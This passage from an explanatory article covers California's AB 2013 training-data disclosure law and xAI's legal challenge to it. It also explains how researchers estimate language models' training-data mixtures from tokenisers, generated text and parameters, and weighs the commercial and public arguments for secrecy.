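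AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026, and is still in force. xAI has asked the courts to block it. In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and xAI appealed. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the appeal court heard arguments on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later. The law contains no penalties of its own, so California would probably have to enforce it through its unfair-competition law.

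### Estimating mixtures from outside

Researchers have also tried to infer mixture ratios from the models themselves, and an early method used the tokeniser. Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair into a new token. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) shows that the order of these merges reveals which pairs were most common in the tokeniser's training text.

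As an invented example, suppose that "er" occurs 20 times per thousand pairs in English and 40 times in German, while "th" occurs 30 times in English and twice in German. If the tokeniser merged "er" before "th", the German share h must satisfy

20(1 − h) + 40h ≥ 30(1 − h) + 2h

So at least 21% of the text was German. A tokeniser has thousands of merges, and each one narrows the possibilities further.

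In tests on known mixtures, inferring the proportions from a tokeniser's merges recovered them with high precision. Applied to released tokenisers, the method gave a non-English share of 39% for GPT-4o and 47% for Mistral NeMo, and a code share of about 60% for GPT-3.5 and Claude. But these are estimates of the tokeniser's training text, which may be quite different from the model's. According to a comment in OLMo-core, Olmo 3's tokeniser is identical to an earlier one with another name, so its merges provide no information about the proportions in Olmo 3's own mix.

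A newer method works from text that the model writes. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, give a model neutral prompts and use a classifier to sort its output into categories such as web text, code and books. They then correct for the classifier's typical mistakes. Suppose it recognises 90% of web text but also mislabels 30% of book text as web. If it labels 66% of the output as web, the true share w satisfies 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.66, so w is 60%. With more categories, they solve the same problem with a matrix:

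p̄ ≈ Cᵀπ

Here p̄ is the classifier's average output, C describes how it confuses the categories, and π is the mixture to find.

Their accuracy score is 100% minus half the sum of the errors in percentage points. With six broad categories, they scored about 95% on the first LLaMA models and an early OLMo model. The score fell to between 62% and 66% for models trained on the Pile, with 17 categories, and to 30% for a coding model with 87 programming languages. On Olmo 3 it was 86%:

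| Category | Actual share | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 76.9% | 75.4% |
| Code | 7.1% | 12.4% |
| Books | 12.6% | 3.4% |
| Stack Exchange | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| arXiv | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Wikipedia | 0.04% | 8.3% |

That score is not very impressive, because web text dominates the mix. Guessing that Olmo 3 trained only on web pages would have scored 77%. For OLMo 2, the same guess would have scored 95.5%, the actual web share, and beaten the method's 89%.

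The estimates for small sources are poor. With the estimated share of 8.3% for Wikipedia, the exposure formula gives more than 130 passes during pretraining, but the actual average was 0.68. Some of the errors probably come from the categories, which were designed for another corpus. Judging by the shares, "Books" corresponds to Olmo 3's scientific PDFs and "Stack Exchange" to its mathematical web pages.

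The method estimates what the model tends to write, which differs slightly from the training mix. These estimates could be closer to effective weight than the mixture ratio is, but Luo, Cui and colleagues compare them only with the documented ratios, which doesn't test this. They also warn that post-training can change what a model writes, so the method may work badly on finished assistants.

In a more controlled test, they replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the training tokens of small GPT-2 models with toxic text, and estimated the shares at 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. These estimates are accurate enough to rank the models, but an error of two or three percentage points would hide the extra documents about AI in Tice and colleagues' experiments, which made up only about 1% of the tokens.

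*Data Proportion Detection*, which the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes, estimates a model's training mixture by combining the proportions in its output with a formula for how mixtures affect performance. *WARP* (2026) estimates the mixture used in fine-tuning from the model's parameters alone, so it works only when those are public. Calculating exposure counts from a mixture ratio estimated by any such method also requires the sizes of the sources and the length of the run. The ratio doesn't show when the model trained on each source.

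### Reasons for secrecy

xAI's main argument is commercial. Its lawsuit calls training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company says that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. It also argues that AB 2013 unconstitutionally forces it to speak and is too vague about how much it must reveal.

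The judge who refused to suspend the law found xAI's trade-secret claim too general. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI had not said that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. The judge accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its compelled-speech argument. Sokhansanj's *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their disclosures without apparent difficulty.

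That is a good reply to xAI's objection to a high-level summary, but it wouldn't answer an objection to publishing training weights, because those disclosures don't contain them. The commercial case for keeping training weights secret is stronger. Mixture ratios and repeat limits can come from hundreds of experiments, and a competitor could use the results without running the experiments. The European Commission says it designed its template to protect the precise way in which developers curate data and train their models.

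A rival that copied a mixture would save some work but would still have to repeat many of the tests. Zhou and colleagues' experiments showed that the best ratio depends on the length of the run, the size of the model and the data available. Ai2 publishes its ratios, though as a non-profit it has less to lose from doing so.

The public also has an interest in the information. The Knight Institute, in its brief supporting California in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that a few large companies control what people can learn about systems that increasingly shape their lives online. California says the summaries help people compare products and judge where biases might come from. The weights matter more than the names of the sources for judging where biases might come from, as the earlier example of hostile phrases in web pages and Wikipedia showed.

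Developers could release some of this information without publishing the whole recipe. Regulators or outside auditors could examine the full record in confidence. A developer could also host the joined search index and return rounded answers, such as "100 to 1,000 exposures, mostly in midtraining". It would have to limit the number of searches, because a competitor with enough answers could work out much of the mixture.
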